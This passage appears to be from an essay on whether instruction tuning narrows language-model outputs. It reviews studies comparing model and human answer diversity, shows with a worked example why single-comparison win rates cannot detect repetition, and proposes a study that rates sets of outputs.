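If a base model's answers vary more than people's do, some narrowing would be an improvement. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compared models with people. They calculated the chance that two independent model answers to the same prompt match, then divided it by the same chance for two human answers. The model's answers are too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. Programs rarely match exactly, so for those they used structural similarity instead.

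On three opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. On programming problems, two of the four were too uniform and two were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. So an instruction-tuned model can be more varied than people at one task and less varied at another.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on people's answers. After about 3,000 examples, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys, and more training also moved them towards 1 on the programming problems. After only a little training, one model that had started close to the human level got worse, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered. In a separate experiment with artificial languages, small models trained from scratch on few examples produced output that was too varied.

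These experiments show that fine-tuning can leave a model's outputs too varied as well as too uniform. They used SFT on large samples of human answers, so they don't show that training on preferences would do the same. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that some families of models lost most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of a model's token predictions and finished outputs.

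The choice of comparison has also caused a dispute about today's tuned models. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. Responses to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will be similar because they share a subject and a format. They found that two responses with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, typically have a similarity score of about 0.7, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. But the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so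 a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to the same request. Schaeffer's team tried to crowdsource some but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

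### What a win rate can't detect

Even if tuned models are both better liked and narrower, the narrowing may not be why people like them. The InstructGPT win rates come from comparisons between single outputs. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for training may have included several outputs from one model, but raters judged each on its own merits, and the ratings did not record whether a model would give the same answer again.

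Suppose a base model's answers to some prompt are 60% poor, 30% good and 10% excellent. Tuned model A never gives the poor answers but keeps the others in the same proportions. Tuned model B gives one good answer every time. If raters always choose the better answer and split evenly on ties, the results are:

| Model | Poor | Good | Excellent | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
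| Base | 60% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| A | 0% | 75% | 25% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

A good answer beats the base model's poor answers and ties with its good ones, so its win rate is 60% + 15% = 75%. An excellent answer has a win rate of 95%. Model A gives good answers three times as often as excellent ones, so its average win rate is 80%.

Model A has lost only poor answers, so all of its narrowing is quality control. Model B has also lost every excellent answer and all but one of the good ones, yet its win rate is only five points lower. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT against GPT-3 had margins of error of 3 to 4 points either way. If A and B were rated in separate comparisons, each with a margin of 4 points, the margin on the gap would be about 5.7 points, so a gap of 5 could be due to chance. With margins of 3 points, the gap would only just exceed its margin of error. Comparing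 the two models directly would make the difference easier to detect, since model A would beat model B 62.5% of the time.

No number of single comparisons could separate model B from a model C that gives a different good answer every time. Both would win exactly 75%. For a given prompt, a model's win rate is a weighted average:

win rate = Σ (probability that the model gives answer y) × (chance that y beats the opponent)

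This sum depends on how good the answers are but not on how much they differ from one another. It is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to win. A win rate therefore doesn't penalise repetition as such, and a model's score falls if it varies its answers to include ones less likely to win.

The results change if a user asks for five answers and keeps the best one. At least one of the five will be excellent 41% of the time with the base model, 76% with model A, and never with model B. Counting ties as half, the base model then beats model B 67% of the time, although it lost 75% of the single comparisons. But its user has to read three poor answers out of five, on average, and recognise the best one. Someone who wants a single quick answer would still be better off with model B.

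### Measuring quality and variety together

The useful figure in the example is the number of different answers a model gives that are at least good. Shypula and colleagues counted something very close to this for computer programs. They took 108 programming problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input, so that a model could write any program that accepted such input. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on every test, even if their code differed.

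The researchers call the variety among valid outputs "effective semantic diversity". Tuned models had more of it than base models, with an effect size of 1.34, and models with preference training had more than models with only SFT. This is the best evidence for the quality-control argument, because it suggests that much of a base model's extra variety comes from invalid outputs.

The same study also contains evidence against the argument. Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, the models with preference training repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. They still came out ahead overall because so many more of their programs were valid. For example, suppose an SFT model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, while a preference-trained model writes 24, of which 12 are different. The second model offers more usable programs, but half of its valid programs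 are duplicates. Repeating those programs didn't make them valid, so at least that part of the narrowing isn't quality control if quality means validity. But validity is a low standard. A program can run and still be pointless, and the programs that the model repeated may have been the better ones.

The researchers also found more effective diversity in tuned models' stories, but this result is harder to interpret. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying the two quality scores together and then by how different the stories were. For example, two base-model stories that each score 0.4 for quality and are 0.9 different would score 0.144 as a pair. Two tuned-model stories that each score 0.8 for quality and are 0.5 different would score 0.32, more than twice as much, despite being much more alike. A language model supplied both the quality and similarity scores, so it isn't known whether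 people would agree with them.

Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model made the RLHF model perform worse and made its summaries of each post less varied. Less varied outputs therefore don't by themselves guarantee a higher rating.

The researchers also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 outputs and a reward model picks one. GPT-4, standing in for human raters, judged the chosen summaries better than both the SFT model's ordinary ones and the RLHF model's. The chosen summaries of different posts varied at least as much in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. A reward model can therefore raise ratings without giving every summary the same style. But the main results don't include how much the chosen summaries of a single post varied, which matters more for the quality-control argument.

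### A study of sets of outputs

Researchers could test whether the narrowing itself raised the ratings by having people judge sets of outputs as well as single ones. They would compare a current base model, prompted with a few worked examples so that it attempts the task, with its tuned version. Each model would write 20 short outputs for each of 100 prompts, and five people would score every output on its own. That makes 20,000 scores, only slightly more than the 18,750 single-response ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected.

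The researchers would next discard the base model's poor outputs and have raters compare the rest with the tuned model's outputs in pairs. The raters would have to be new, because some outputs will have passed the first round by luck. If the tuned model's lead disappears, it came from writing fewer poor outputs, and any further narrowing added nothing to it. If most of the lead remains, tuning did more than remove poor outputs. It may, for example, have made the good ones better or more conventional.

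In the final stage, raters would compare two sets of five outputs to the same prompt, one with outputs that are much alike and one with outputs that differ in their ideas. Both sets would have the same average score from the first round, the same spread of scores and about the same length. Raters would say which set they would rather receive, and then which single output they would keep. If variety adds nothing beyond the quality of each output, the two sets should do equally well. If people prefer the varied set, narrowing removes something they value that single comparisons don't measure. This could happen even though raters in the poetry contests put little value on originality, because they saw only two poems at a time and had no reason to tire of a repeated idea such as soothing coffee.

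The tuned model may not write enough varied outputs for this, but different prompts could help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several prompts for metaphors, including one that told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable metaphors from 48% to about 35%. They didn't check whether the metaphors were still good, so the new outputs would need their own scores.

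The prompts should include requests for names, slogans and ideas, where people often want a choice, and some factual questions as a check. If five answers to a question about a date all differ, at least four are wrong, so raters should prefer the uniform set. If they chose the varied set anyway, they would be rewarding variety for its own sake.

Such a study would measure only how much one user values variety. If ten thousand people each ask for one metaphor about time and most get a comparison to a river, each may be satisfied, because none of them sees what the others got. To measure the loss of variety across users, researchers would have to show readers a sample of what many users received, alongside what the same number of people wrote without a model.
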